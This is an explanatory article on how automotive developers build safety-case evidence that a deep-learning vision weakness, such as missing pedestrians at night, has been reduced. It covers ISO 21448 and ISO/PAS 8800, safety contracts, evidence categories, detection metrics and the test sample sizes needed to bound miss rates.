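# Evidence that a known weakness in deep-learning vision has been reduced: choosing it, testing it and stating what remains uncertain

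## From a weakness in image recognition to a claim about safety

Developers of automated vehicles rely heavily on deep neural networks to detect the people, vehicles and signs around the vehicle. A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic, and it learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. These networks do well on average, but their failures follow patterns. A network may detect nearly every pedestrian by day and miss many at night, or fail to detect a traffic light against a low sun. Regulators increasingly expect a maker to address these patterns in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For each known weakness, the maker has to show how much the risk has fallen and how much uncertainty remains.

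### How a detector works and how testers count its mistakes

Training starts with images in which people have drawn a rectangle, the bounding box, around each object and named its class. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, set out the usual procedure. The developer collects N pairs, each an image x with its labels y. The network has a large set of adjustable numbers θ, its parameters, and computes from each image a probability for every possible answer. A loss function then measures how badly those probabilities fit the labels, typically as

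L(θ) = − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ), summed over the N pairs.

If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that label adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1, it adds about 2.3. Software changes the parameters in small steps that lower the total loss, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. The result is a set of correlations between pixels and boxes, and nothing in the procedure requires them to match what a human would call a pedestrian. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that the standard loss doesn't account for how much more dangerous it is to mistake a person for road surface than a bus for a truck.

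For each new image, the trained detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and discards every box that scores below it. Lowering the threshold detects some pedestrians who would otherwise be missed but also produces more false alarms, so a miss rate means little unless the threshold is reported with it.

Testers decide whether a detector's box is right by comparing it with the labelled box using intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the label is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives 0.6. At 20 pixels too far, the result is 0.33. A common rule accepts a match at 0.5 or above and lets each label match only one box.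 An unmatched label counts as a miss, and an unmatched box counts as a false detection. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of labelled objects. Under a stricter rule of 0.7, the box that scored 0.6 would count as a false detection and its pedestrian as a miss, although the detector's output has not changed.

Common metrics count every missed object equally. Willers and colleagues describe a car that travels at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car needs a minute to cover that distance, so the miss almost certainly does no harm, but it counts as much as missing a pedestrian directly in front of the car.

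### From a wrong output to a dangerous manoeuvre

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), gives the car industry's standard account of how a weakness becomes a danger. The account starts with a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in a function's specification or performance that can lead to a hazard even though nothing is broken. The weakness has no effect until the vehicle encounters a triggering condition, such as glare or rain. The component then produces a wrong output, which may cause the vehicle to behave hazardously.

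Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the chain with a stop sign. The network is sensitive to small, odd changes in an image (the insufficiency). Someone places a specially designed patch in the scene (the triggering condition). The network misses the sign (the wrong output), and the vehicle may drive through the junction (the hazardous behaviour).

A car can behave correctly even when its network gives a wrong output. In one example from Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, the network mistakes an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop for a different sign with the same meaning, so the car still behaves correctly. The paper calls the wrong output an error and a malfunction of the whole vehicle a failure. Measures inside the network should reduce its insufficiencies, while measures in the surrounding system should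 stop errors from turning into failures. The word "mitigation" covers both kinds of measure.

This differs from an ordinary defect, such as a broken wire in a camera (a hardware fault) or a sign error in the code that puts objects on the wrong side of the car (a software bug). Those defects make the vehicle depart from its design, and an engineer who finds them can repair them. A network that misses a man in dark clothes is computing exactly what its parameters determine, with no broken part or faulty line of code to fix. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with hardware and software faults and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO grants that functional insufficiencies could be read as a kind of systematic fault, but prescribes separate measures for them. European law makes the same division. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses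 "functional safety" for malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without any system fault, including missed detections and disturbances such as fog or sunlight.

A programmer who fixes a bug can usually explain why the error cannot recur, but nobody can give an equally good explanation after retraining a network. Abrecht and colleagues note that two networks that perform equally well by their loss functions can have entirely different weaknesses, none of them obvious.

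### The main weaknesses

Brittleness means that a change to an image can alter the result even when the image's meaning stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey, and the detected class changed to "person". On the road, the same weakness can appear as flicker, where the box around a pedestrian appears in one video frame, vanishes in the next and then returns. This makes it harder for software to track moving objects.

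Poor generalisation appears when conditions differ from those in the training data. In an example from Sämann and colleagues, a network trained on European-looking cities loses accuracy in Asia. A camera mounted at a new angle can have the same effect.

Confidence scores are often unreliable, and usually too high. For example, a network that has no class for electric scooters may label a scooter rider "pedestrian" with a high score, because the usual final step of the calculation divides all the probability among the classes that exist. Abrecht and colleagues therefore warn against reading such scores as the probability that a prediction is correct. Willers and colleagues add that networks with a very common type of layer can produce arbitrarily high scores on data far from anything in their training. This matters for safety because a trustworthy low score could prompt the vehicle to brake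 or to give more weight to another sensor.

Opacity is the lack of any readable account of how the network reached its output. One partial remedy is a heatmap, which marks the image areas that most influenced a result. Sämann and colleagues describe how an expert might use one to find that a network relies on only part of the body to recognise a pedestrian, and will therefore miss somebody when that part is hidden. Ordinary test scores would not reveal this unless the test images included such people. According to Abrecht and colleagues, opacity means that evaluators can mostly only run statistical tests on the network as a black box, which is why so much of the evidence in this field consists of failure rates.

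All three lists of weaknesses come from the car industry. Sämann and colleagues worked at Valeo and Volkswagen, and the other two groups at Bosch. The lists partly overlap.

| Matter | Sämann and colleagues: five insufficiencies | Willers and colleagues: nine concerns | Abrecht and colleagues: fourteen concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness | Lack of robustness | Brittleness | Brittleness |
| New conditions | Lack of generalisation | Unrepresentative data; change over time; rare critical situations | Seven concerns, including poor coverage, domain mismatch and change over time |
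| Confidence | Part of "lack of plausibility" | Unreliable confidence | Difficulty of quantifying uncertainty |
| Opacity | Lack of explainability | Incomprehensible behaviour | Incomprehensibility |
| Slow computation | Lack of efficiency | No separate entry | Part of performance evaluation |
| Flawed tests | No separate entry | Test data too close to training data; poor labels; metrics that ignore safety | The same three, refined |

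Two of the fourteen concerns listed by Abrecht and colleagues had no counterpart in the earlier Bosch list. One is the mismatch between what engineers intend, what they specify and what the network does. It is counted in the table under new conditions because it stems largely from the impossibility of fully specifying the open road. The other is the side effects of choices made in building the model, which fit none of the table's rows. The larger difference is that Sämann and colleagues list properties that a network lacks, while both Bosch groups list the sources of the trouble, some of which lie in the tests. If near-identical video frames are in both the training and the test data, the measured miss rate will be misleadingly low, however the network performs on the road.

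Sämann and colleagues treat changed lighting as a matter of generalisation, whereas Abrecht and colleagues list illumination among the causes of brittleness, so a pedestrian missed at night could be given either label. It is therefore better for a safety case to name the triggering condition and the wrong output than to rely on the label.

### What a safety case contains and who asks for one

A safety case has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim might be that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians at night. The evidence might include test results, road recordings and records of the design process. The argument must justify why results from particular roads and a particular version of the software support the claim. A critic can doubt that the evidence is sufficient or that the argument is complete. Doubt about whether the argument is complete is called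 assurance uncertainty.

Binding rules now call for safety cases. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety-case approach at their centre. Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month, while an official of the responsible working party told AFP that he expected January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China backed the rules under a separate agreement. Each country in that agreement must still take the rules through its own national process and may decline them, according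 to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The European Union already requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that their systems are free of unreasonable risk, under a 2022 regulation that the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended in March. China is drafting mandatory national standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The ISO documents are voluntary. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 remains current while ISO works on a second edition, which reached the working-draft stage in July 2026. Its companion on machine learning, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is also due for revision.

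### Applied, reduced, reduced enough

In an invented example, a car has a camera network that misses pedestrians at night and a run-time monitor that checks the network or its inputs and flags doubtful outputs. The developer's target is for at most 5% of night encounters to end with the pedestrian neither detected by the network nor flagged by the monitor. An encounter is one pedestrian met in one recording, however many video frames that pedestrian appears in.

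A requirement of this form is a safety contract, a guarantee that a component must meet, with a numerical target and the assumptions under which it holds. Willers and colleagues describe earlier work by Burton and colleagues that builds safety arguments from such contracts. The assumptions here might include a clean lens, working headlamps and a top speed. They would also have to specify how early a detection must come, because a detection is of little use if it comes too late for the car to stop.

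Now the developer adds several thousand night images to the training data and retrains the network. The training records can easily prove that the developer applied this mitigation, but they don't show how many pedestrians the new network misses.

The claim that the mitigation reduced the weakness is a separate one, and it may be false. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to fool it. This can make the network less accurate on ordinary images or more vulnerable to other kinds of disturbance. Test results can also suggest a reduction that isn't real. Willers and colleagues warn that developers who keep training until the network meets its goals on a test set have in effect tuned it to that set, and will overestimate its performance.

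Whether the mitigation reduced the weakness enough depends on the target. If the share of night encounters with neither a detection nor a flag falls from 20% to 10%, it has halved but may still be twice the permitted level. The developer can also support the safety claim without changing the network. A better monitor might flag most of the missed pedestrians, or the maker might bar the car from driving at night, since ISO includes functional restrictions among its measures. Both reduce the risk but leave the network's weakness in place, so the developer has to state in the safety case whether the risk or the weakness has been reduced.

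The 5% figure is arbitrary here. A real target has to follow from an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle, and the European Commission defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Turning that level of risk into a percentage for one camera network requires further assumptions about how often pedestrians step into the road, how fast the car travels and what its other sensors detect. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the target may be wrong too, even if the network meets it.

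Suppose, finally, that testers record 200 night encounters with the retrained network. It misses 30 pedestrians, and the monitor flags 22 of those misses. The other eight are 4% of encounters, which is below the target even though the network alone misses 15%. But 200 encounters are a small sample. If the true share of unflagged misses were 6%, and the encounters were independent, testers would still see eight or fewer about one time in seven.

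## Choosing evidence for each claim

A limit like the 5% in the night example has to come from a safety goal for the whole vehicle, such as not hitting pedestrians. Until that goal is translated into a contract for the network, the developer can't tell which evidence would support a claim that the network meets the contract.

### From a safety goal to a contract

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, derives a requirement for a network that detects stop signs. An analysis of the whole vehicle sets a limit on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers compare this limit with the number of signs the car is expected to encounter over that distance to find the acceptable chance of missing any single sign. Because the camera records each sign in many frames, they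 must also decide how many detections the car needs before it acts. Top speed and worst-case braking determine how early those detections must come. The resulting requirement is that the network detect stop signs on the car's path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.

Developers then have to translate this requirement again, because tests of a network compare boxes in images and don't measure distances on a road. Hawkins combines the requirement with limits on false detections and position errors, and replaces all three with a minimum mean average precision of 0.90. This composite score reflects misses, false detections and box accuracy. Somebody has to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies the three original limits, which is difficult because the score can stay the same while misses rise and false detections fall.

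Each translation can lose part of what people wanted. Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions*, call this problem the semantic gap. Society and the law expect things of a vehicle that nobody has fully put into words, and engineers have to turn them into complete and consistent technical requirements. Machine learning widens the gap because the training data takes the place of a detailed specification. Developers use it to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down rules for doing so.

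Their example contract for a pedestrian detector in a city covers people 50 to 250 cm in size at distances of 3 to 50 metres. The network must detect anyone who is less than half hidden by other objects. In every frame, the box must be within 20 cm of the true position and the confidence score must be at least 70%. The contract is for a system in which engineers know the quality of the camera signal, and another component checks the detections over time and against radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers).

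The authors say that this contract is not necessarily complete, and it's easy to find gaps. "Size" could mean height or length, so it is unclear whether the contract covers somebody lying in the road. The contract also sets no limit on how many frames in a row the network may miss a person, although a car at 50 km/h covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds. In a paper of his own, Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, includes tolerable runs of consecutive errors among the things that engineers need to define. He writes the general form of a contract as

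for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i)),

where A stands for the assumptions, M(i) for the system's output and G for the guarantees. No realistic system can be shown to satisfy this for every input, so the safety case makes a weaker claim:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC.

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the system keeps its guarantees. The actual probability that it keeps them depends on how often each kind of scene occurs on the road, which nobody knows exactly.

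Burton and colleagues suggest, as an example target, that 95% of inputs should produce a correct detection with a confidence score above a threshold such as 70%, and that the remaining errors should be spread equally across all scenarios. Without the requirement to spread errors equally, a network could miss every pedestrian at night and still reach 95% if night scenes made up no more than 5% of the test data and it detected everyone else.

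### Four categories of evidence

Burton and colleagues define a failure as a breach of the contract. Their causal chain resembles ISO's, but it starts earlier, with causes such as gaps in the training data, and it ends in a failure only if nothing later in the system corrects the wrong output. They define four categories of evidence, which address different links in the chain.

To measure the residual failure rate, testers run the network on labelled recordings and count how often it breaks the contract. The authors doubt that this count can support a safety case alone, because testers can try only a limited number of inputs and the network's brittleness makes it risky to generalise from them. They want test reports to state the range of conditions tested, justify how much overlap they count as a match, and break the failures down by type and cause.

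Evaluations of insufficiencies examine the middle of the chain, meaning whether the network has a particular weakness and what triggers it. To test for brittleness, testers can use real recordings of rain and add artificial noise, blur or colour shifts to clear images. They should base the strength of these changes on data about the sensor and the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Such tests can expose a weakness that good average performance hides. But a network may tolerate every kind of blur and still miss people in dark coats. Burton adds that developers must show a clear correlation between the measured property and dangerous failures.

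Developers apply design-time controls, such as adding night images to the training data, at the start of the chain to keep an insufficiency from arising. Burton and colleagues concede that developers often measure how thoroughly they applied a control, without measuring a direct link between it and the network's performance. In their table of measures for pedestrian detection, the metric for a balanced training set is how much of the ODD the data covers, so a high score shows only that the developer applied the control.

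The same category includes tools for exploring test results. Burton and colleagues, for example, plot the height of each pedestrian in pixels against how well the network's output matched the label. Taller pedestrians generally had better scores, but a group of tall ones had poor scores, and some of those images showed cyclists. This suggested that the network detects cyclists badly, a hypothesis the developers would still have to test.

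Operation-time controls are meant to stop a wrong output from causing a failure. A run-time monitor might compare the camera with radar, use a map to detect that the car has left its ODD, or flag images that are unlike the training data. The usual measure is diagnostic coverage, the share of errors of a given kind that the control catches. This share is weak evidence on its own because it doesn't measure how many errors there are. A monitor that catches 90% of misses leaves 2% of pedestrians undetected and unflagged if the network misses 20%, but 0.5% if the network misses 5%. Retraining can also make the figure out of date, because the remaining misses may be of a kind that the monitor rarely catches.

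The developer therefore has to set the targets for network and monitor together. In the night example, they meet the limit if

miss rate × (1 − coverage) ≤ 5%.

The monitor has to catch at least two thirds of the misses if the miss rate is 15%, and at least three quarters if it is 20%. Burton notes that some errors, such as missed objects, may have no effective run-time control, which makes the design more important. Even with all four categories, the developer has to infer how the system will perform on the road. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible.

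### The evidence workstream

Burton and colleagues also propose an "evidence workstream", a procedure for choosing measures and producing evidence about them. A method developer builds the measure, a data engineer manages the datasets, a test engineer specifies the tests, and a safety engineer ensures that the results are valid evidence for the safety case.

The work starts with a catalogue of possible measures for each known insufficiency, which method developers and safety engineers rank by priority. For pedestrians missed at night, the catalogue might contain extra night images, an infrared camera and a monitor that compares the camera with radar. The test engineer designs a test of effectiveness before the team implements the chosen measures. This order is sensible because people who already have results may be tempted to pick a test that suits them. The method developer and the safety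 engineer define metrics that reflect safety, and the data engineer checks whether the data could show a statistically significant effect. If the recordings contain only a dozen pedestrians at night, the test isn't worth running yet.

The team then implements the highest-priority measures and compares them on the specified tests. It adds the effective measures to the system and their test results to the safety case. If a measure fails, the team can test it in combination with another, or choose a new one from the catalogue and design tests for it. The team can also revisit the requirements or the architecture, for instance by adding another component.

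The roles are only partly separated, since the method developer helps define the metrics and also runs the tests. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter process, in which a separate assurance team creates the verification data, searches for rare and difficult cases, and withholds the data from the developers until the model is final.

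A team that keeps trying measures until one passes will sometimes accept a useless one. If each useless measure has a 5% chance of passing by luck, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance that at least one passes. The safety case should therefore report the measures that failed, and the team should test the successful one again on new data.

### Sorting by source or by concern

Schwalbe and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception in Automotive Applications*, begin with four insufficiencies of neural networks: their black-box nature, simple performance problems, incorrect internal logic and instability. They break down the resulting safety requirements, classify the available sources of evidence and argue that a safety case for a network needs diverse evidence. Sorting evidence by source helps with this because it can reveal that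 several results have the same origin. For example, if three test reports are based on one set of recordings, a systematic labelling error in those recordings would undermine all three. However, a developer can't tell from the source of a result how good the result has to be.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question more directly. A team of AI, safety and domain experts lists the concerns that apply to a system and breaks each one into goals narrow enough to measure. The team turns these goals into requirements that can be verified as either true or false. It then applies metrics and mitigations throughout the system's life cycle, repeating the process until every requirement is true.

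The authors demonstrate the method on a driverless regional train, with a network that marks which pixels of a camera image show the track. One of their concerns is a lack of robustness. The team has to provide an argument, approved by experts, that deliberate attacks on the images are not relevant to this train. It also has to search for unknown conditions that degrade the network and test it on them. And for each condition i that the ODD lists, such as bad weather or dust on the lens, the network has to satisfy

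PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ,

where PI is a performance score, Dᵢ is a dataset that shows the condition, and vᵢ is a threshold that the team sets beforehand. Because each condition has its own threshold, good results in clear weather can't compensate for bad ones in fog.

Labels may also be inaccurate. For example, one annotator might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track. One proposed check is to train the same kind of network twice, once on accurate labels and once on labels that the team has altered in a controlled way. The difference between the two networks' performance on accurately labelled test images must stay below a threshold. The proposal also requires a human inspector to review more than x% of the labels.

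Schnitzer and colleagues leave x and the other thresholds open because the values depend on the application. They concede that meeting all the requirements gives no estimate of the probability of harm, and that breaking a concern into parts can leave part of it untested. For instance, a network might pass separate tests in fog and in darkness but still fail in fog at night.

### Testing the measures from the last round

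ISO/PAS 8800, the ISO document on machine learning in road vehicles, makes this work iterative. In Hawkins's account, developers may have to go back after tests and safety analyses to refine the network's requirements and the description of the conditions it has to handle. They also report known insufficiencies, and the conditions that trigger them, to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can add mitigations at that level. The document requires an argument that the chosen combination of measures is effective.

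Burton describes a repeated process in which developers measure failure rates, evaluate insufficiencies and test the run-time controls. If the results don't make a convincing case, developers use them to choose further design-time measures, then measure again to see whether those changes worked.

In the night example, the developer might find in the first round that the network misses too many pedestrians after dark, and so add night images. In the second round, the developer tests the effect of those images and might find that most of the remaining misses are people partly hidden by parked cars. The third round tests the developer's response to that problem. The loop ends when the evidence is convincing or when the developer restricts the system, such as by barring it from unlit roads. The argument can still be revised after release. A 2024 draft of the ISO document includes field data collection,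 retraining and periodic re-evaluation of the argument.

Every round also uses up test data, because developers can end up tuning the network to the test set, as Willers and colleagues warn. In Hawkins's example, developers set aside 20% of about 52,000 road images for internal testing and use them to choose among many candidate networks. People outside the development team create a separate dataset to verify the chosen network. If that network failed and the developers studied its failures to plan the next round, they would need new verification data as well.

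### Five criteria for choosing

These methods suggest five criteria for comparing possible pieces of evidence: directness, independence, sensitivity to failure, coverage of the triggering condition, and cost.

Evidence is direct if few assumptions separate the measurement from the claim. Picardi and colleagues insist that verification evidence must show that the network meets its safety requirements, not just that it performs well in general. For a claim about detecting pedestrians at night, a count of missed pedestrians in night recordings is direct evidence. A heatmap suggesting that the network now relies on the whole body is indirect, because someone still has to show that this reliance leads to fewer misses.

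The evidence should also be independent of the data the developer used to create the fix. Keeping the files separate may not be enough, because if the new training images and the test recordings come from the same streets on the same evenings, the network may do well on the test and badly elsewhere.

A sensitive test is one that the network would probably fail if the claim were false. Suppose testers record 20 independent night encounters and accept the network if it misses at most one pedestrian. A network with a true miss rate of 10%, twice what the testers want to allow, would pass about 39% of the time. Testers can make the test more sensitive by recording more encounters or including harder ones. Hawkins adds images at the extremes of each condition and difficult combinations, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. Deliberately hard images help testers find failures, but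 the failure rate on them is not an estimate of the rate on ordinary roads.

The test also has to cover the triggering condition as it occurs in the ODD. "Night" can include unlit lanes, wet streets that reflect headlamps, and glare from oncoming cars. Darkened daytime images are easy to produce but may lack these reflections and glare, so the developer has to justify using them. Schnitzer and colleagues propose comparing real and synthetic images by how the network performs on them and how its internal units respond.

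Cost limits how much of this a developer can do. Hawkins lists six features of a scene, such as rain, fog and glare, each with three or four levels. That makes 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. A developer can save money by discarding clearly ineffective measures with cheap synthetic tests and testing only the rest on real recordings. If the evidence for a claim is still too expensive, the developer should narrow the claim instead of accepting weaker evidence.

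The following table applies the criteria to the night example. The developer should write the last column before testing starts, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% limit is strict enough for the vehicle's safety goal | Derivation from the vehicle's risk limit, with data on speed, braking and how often pedestrians appear | With realistic values, the 5% limit allows more risk than the goal permits |
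| The developer added suitable night images | Training records and an independent check of a sample of labels | The images are missing from the training run, or many labels are wrong |
| The retrained network misses fewer pedestrians at night | Both versions run on the same new night recordings, made by people outside the development team | The retrained network misses as many pedestrians as the old one, or more |
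| The improvement extends to all the night conditions in the ODD | Separate miss rates for unlit roads, rain, glare and partly hidden people | The miss rate in one of these conditions stays the same or rises |
| The monitor catches enough of the remaining misses | The monitor tested on misses by the retrained network | With a network miss rate of 15%, the monitor catches clearly fewer than two thirds of them |
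| At most 5% of night encounters end with neither a detection nor a flag | Whole encounters counted in new recordings that represent the ODD | The share is clearly above 5% |
| The contract's assumptions hold in use | Checks of the lens, headlamps and speed limiter | The car keeps driving with a dirty lens or exceeds the assumed speed |

A result can also leave a claim undecided. In the earlier example, eight unflagged misses in 200 encounters neither refute the 5% claim nor establish it.

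### Can the catalogue become a checklist?

A catalogue of methods is easy to misuse as a checklist. Schnitzer and colleagues put their requirements in a table, following IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems that recommends actions for particular problems in the same format. A team could mark every row as true and still have a network that misses too many people, because the team set the thresholds too low or left a concern off its list. Either could realistically happen, since nobody has established, for example, what share of a network's internal units a test must activate to be sufficient, and the lists of concerns keep growing. The list that Schnitzer and colleagues use for the train expands an earlier one by Willers and colleagues.

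A catalogue only lists possible evidence, and the developer still has to argue that the evidence supports the claim. ISO takes this position in ISO/PAS 8800, which slides by the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs quote as stating that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would achieve an acceptably low residual risk from AI. ISO/PAS 8800 instead offers principles for building an argument specific to each project. Adler (2022), writing in the German standards newsletter KANBrief, similarly wants regulators to concentrate on the claims at the top of a safety case, because a detailed requirement lower down may not belong in a valid argument for a particular system.

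This answer is good when the team has linked an item to a claim and to a result that would refute that claim. Training records would satisfy a checklist, but in the table above they support only the claim that the developer added the images. The answer is weaker for concerns nobody has thought of. Schnitzer and colleagues leave their list open to additions and require a search for unknown weaknesses, but neither step can prove that the list is complete.

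The argument can also become a formality. One of their sample requirements is that at least n independent experts approve the reasons for the network's design, and a team in a hurry may collect n signatures just to meet the requirement. It is largely up to the assessors to prevent this. They need more expertise to judge an argument than to check a list, and enough authority to reject a weak argument.

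## Failure rates measured on test data

A miss rate measured on labelled recordings applies to one version of the network at one confidence threshold. It is a reliable estimate of the miss rate on the road only if the labels are correct and the recordings resemble the places where the car will drive.

### What average scores hide

Most published comparisons of detectors instead use a composite score, usually mean average precision. To compute it, testers gradually lower the confidence threshold. At each step they record the detector's precision (the share of its boxes that are right) and recall (the share of labelled objects it finds, or one minus the miss rate). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mean average precision.

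Suppose a detector handles ten classes, and its average precision for pedestrians falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If the other nine classes each gain 0.03, the mean average precision still rises by 0.007. This score also averages over all confidence thresholds, although a car's detector runs at only one. Like other common metrics, it ignores how far each object is from the car.

Researchers who work on pedestrian detection have their own composite, the log-average miss rate, which has similar drawbacks. It is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds, where the detector makes between 0.01 and 1 false detections per image. They usually compute it on the "reasonable" subset, which excludes pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall or less than 65% visible.

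Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, examined whether this score favours the detectors that are best at finding the people a car might hit. They trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and tested them on CityPersons, a set of labelled street images. The designs date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are no longer impressive, but the problem with the metric doesn't depend on how good the scores are.

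The authors used labels that show which pixels belong to which person. They put pedestrians largely hidden by objects or other people into separate groups, and divided the clearly visible ones into foreground and background. The dividing line is the distance a car needs to stop from 30 km/h:

d = 2 m + 4 m + v²/(2μg) + v·t.

The 2 metres are a margin, and the 4 metres are the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. If the speed v is 8.33 m/s, the friction coefficient μ is 0.3 (a slippery road), gravity g is 9.81 m/s² and the processing time t is 0.4 seconds, then d is 22 metres, rounded up. A person 1.7 metres tall at that distance is about 190 pixels high in the image, so clearly visible people at least that many pixels high count as foreground in the paper.

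They also sorted the false detections by type. In their view, a box of the wrong size around a real person does little harm, but a "ghost detection", a box with no pedestrian near it, can seriously disrupt the car. Their new metric is the log-average miss rate for foreground pedestrians, with the nine thresholds set by ghost detections alone. The table gives mean scores over the 11 runs in percent (lower is better), with 95% confidence intervals for the new metric.

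| Network design | "Reasonable" subset | Foreground, all false detections | Foreground, ghost detections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.0) |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 (2.5 to 3.1) |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 (1.9 to 2.4) |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 (1.2 to 2.5) |

BGC-HRNet-w32 has the best mean on every metric. Behind it the order reverses: MDLA-UP-34 drops from second place to last, and FPN-ResNet-50 rises from last to second. The drop is better supported than the rise, because the interval for FPN-ResNet-50 overlaps with that of CSP-ResNet-50. These intervals also cover only the randomness of training. The dataset has just 348 foreground pedestrians, so one percentage point is three or four people. (To compare two particular networks, testers would pair their results on the same pedestrians.)

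The standard score had mostly measured performance on the 1,269 clearly visible pedestrians in the background. The four designs rank in the same order on background scores as they do on the "reasonable" subset.

Feifel and colleagues then looked for a threshold at which a detector misses nobody in the foreground. At a very low threshold of 0.01, 37 of the 44 detectors missed nobody, and the other seven each missed one person. Low thresholds also produce ghost detections, in which the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there. Even the detector with the fewest produced 0.48 per image at the highest threshold that kept its foreground misses to a minimum. This threshold varied so much between training runs of the same design that developers have to find it separately for each trained network. It also may not suit other conditions, which is a problem with LiDAR too.

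The foreground group is a better guide to danger than the "reasonable" subset, but it is too narrow for a safety case. It excludes people mostly hidden by a parked car, even if they are about to step into the road. Because the cut-off is a height in pixels, a child one metre tall counts as foreground only within about 13 metres, which is much shorter than the stopping distance. At 50 km/h the same formula gives a stopping distance of 45 metres, so some of the "background" group would become critical.

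### What a test without failures can prove

A perfect result on 348 pedestrians doesn't mean that the true miss rate is zero. Let p be the true rate. If the tested units are independent, the chance of seeing no miss in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want to show that p is at most α, and they accept a probability δ that a network over the limit passes anyway. Among the networks over the limit, those just above α have the best chance of passing, so the test needs

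(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = 5% and δ = 0.05, ln δ / ln(1 − α) = −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, so testers need 59 units without a miss. With the same δ, they need 299 for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or approximately 3/α.

δ is the maximum probability that a network whose failure rate is over the limit will pass the test, here one in twenty. It is not the probability that the network under test is over the limit. To calculate that, testers would also need to estimate, before the test, how likely the network was to be over the limit.

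For the 37 detectors with no foreground misses, 348 independent pedestrians would support an upper limit of about 0.9% on the rate of such misses. The evidence is weaker than that because several pedestrians may appear in one image, and because Feifel and colleagues used this dataset to choose both the final version of each network and its threshold.

Real tests usually produce some failures. If testers see k misses in n units, they can still support the limit α when a network exactly at the limit would produce k or fewer misses with a probability of at most δ:

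Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to k.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n units fail. The next table gives the smallest n that satisfies this at δ = 0.05.

| Misses observed | Units needed for 5% | Units needed for 1% | Units needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

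In the earlier night example, the network and monitor together missed eight pedestrians in 200 encounters. The measured failure rate is 4%, but its upper limit at 95% confidence is about 7.1%, which is above the 5% target. Eight failures in 286 encounters would have supported the target.

Testers have to fix the number of encounters, n, and the permitted number of misses in advance. Suppose they plan 59 encounters with no misses allowed, see one miss, and extend the test to 93 encounters, passing the network if it misses no more. A network with a true miss rate of 5% then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

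A good network can also fail a small test that allows no misses. A network with a true miss rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, still has a 45% chance of at least one miss in 59 encounters. If the developer expects a rate near 1%, a longer test that allows a few misses is better.

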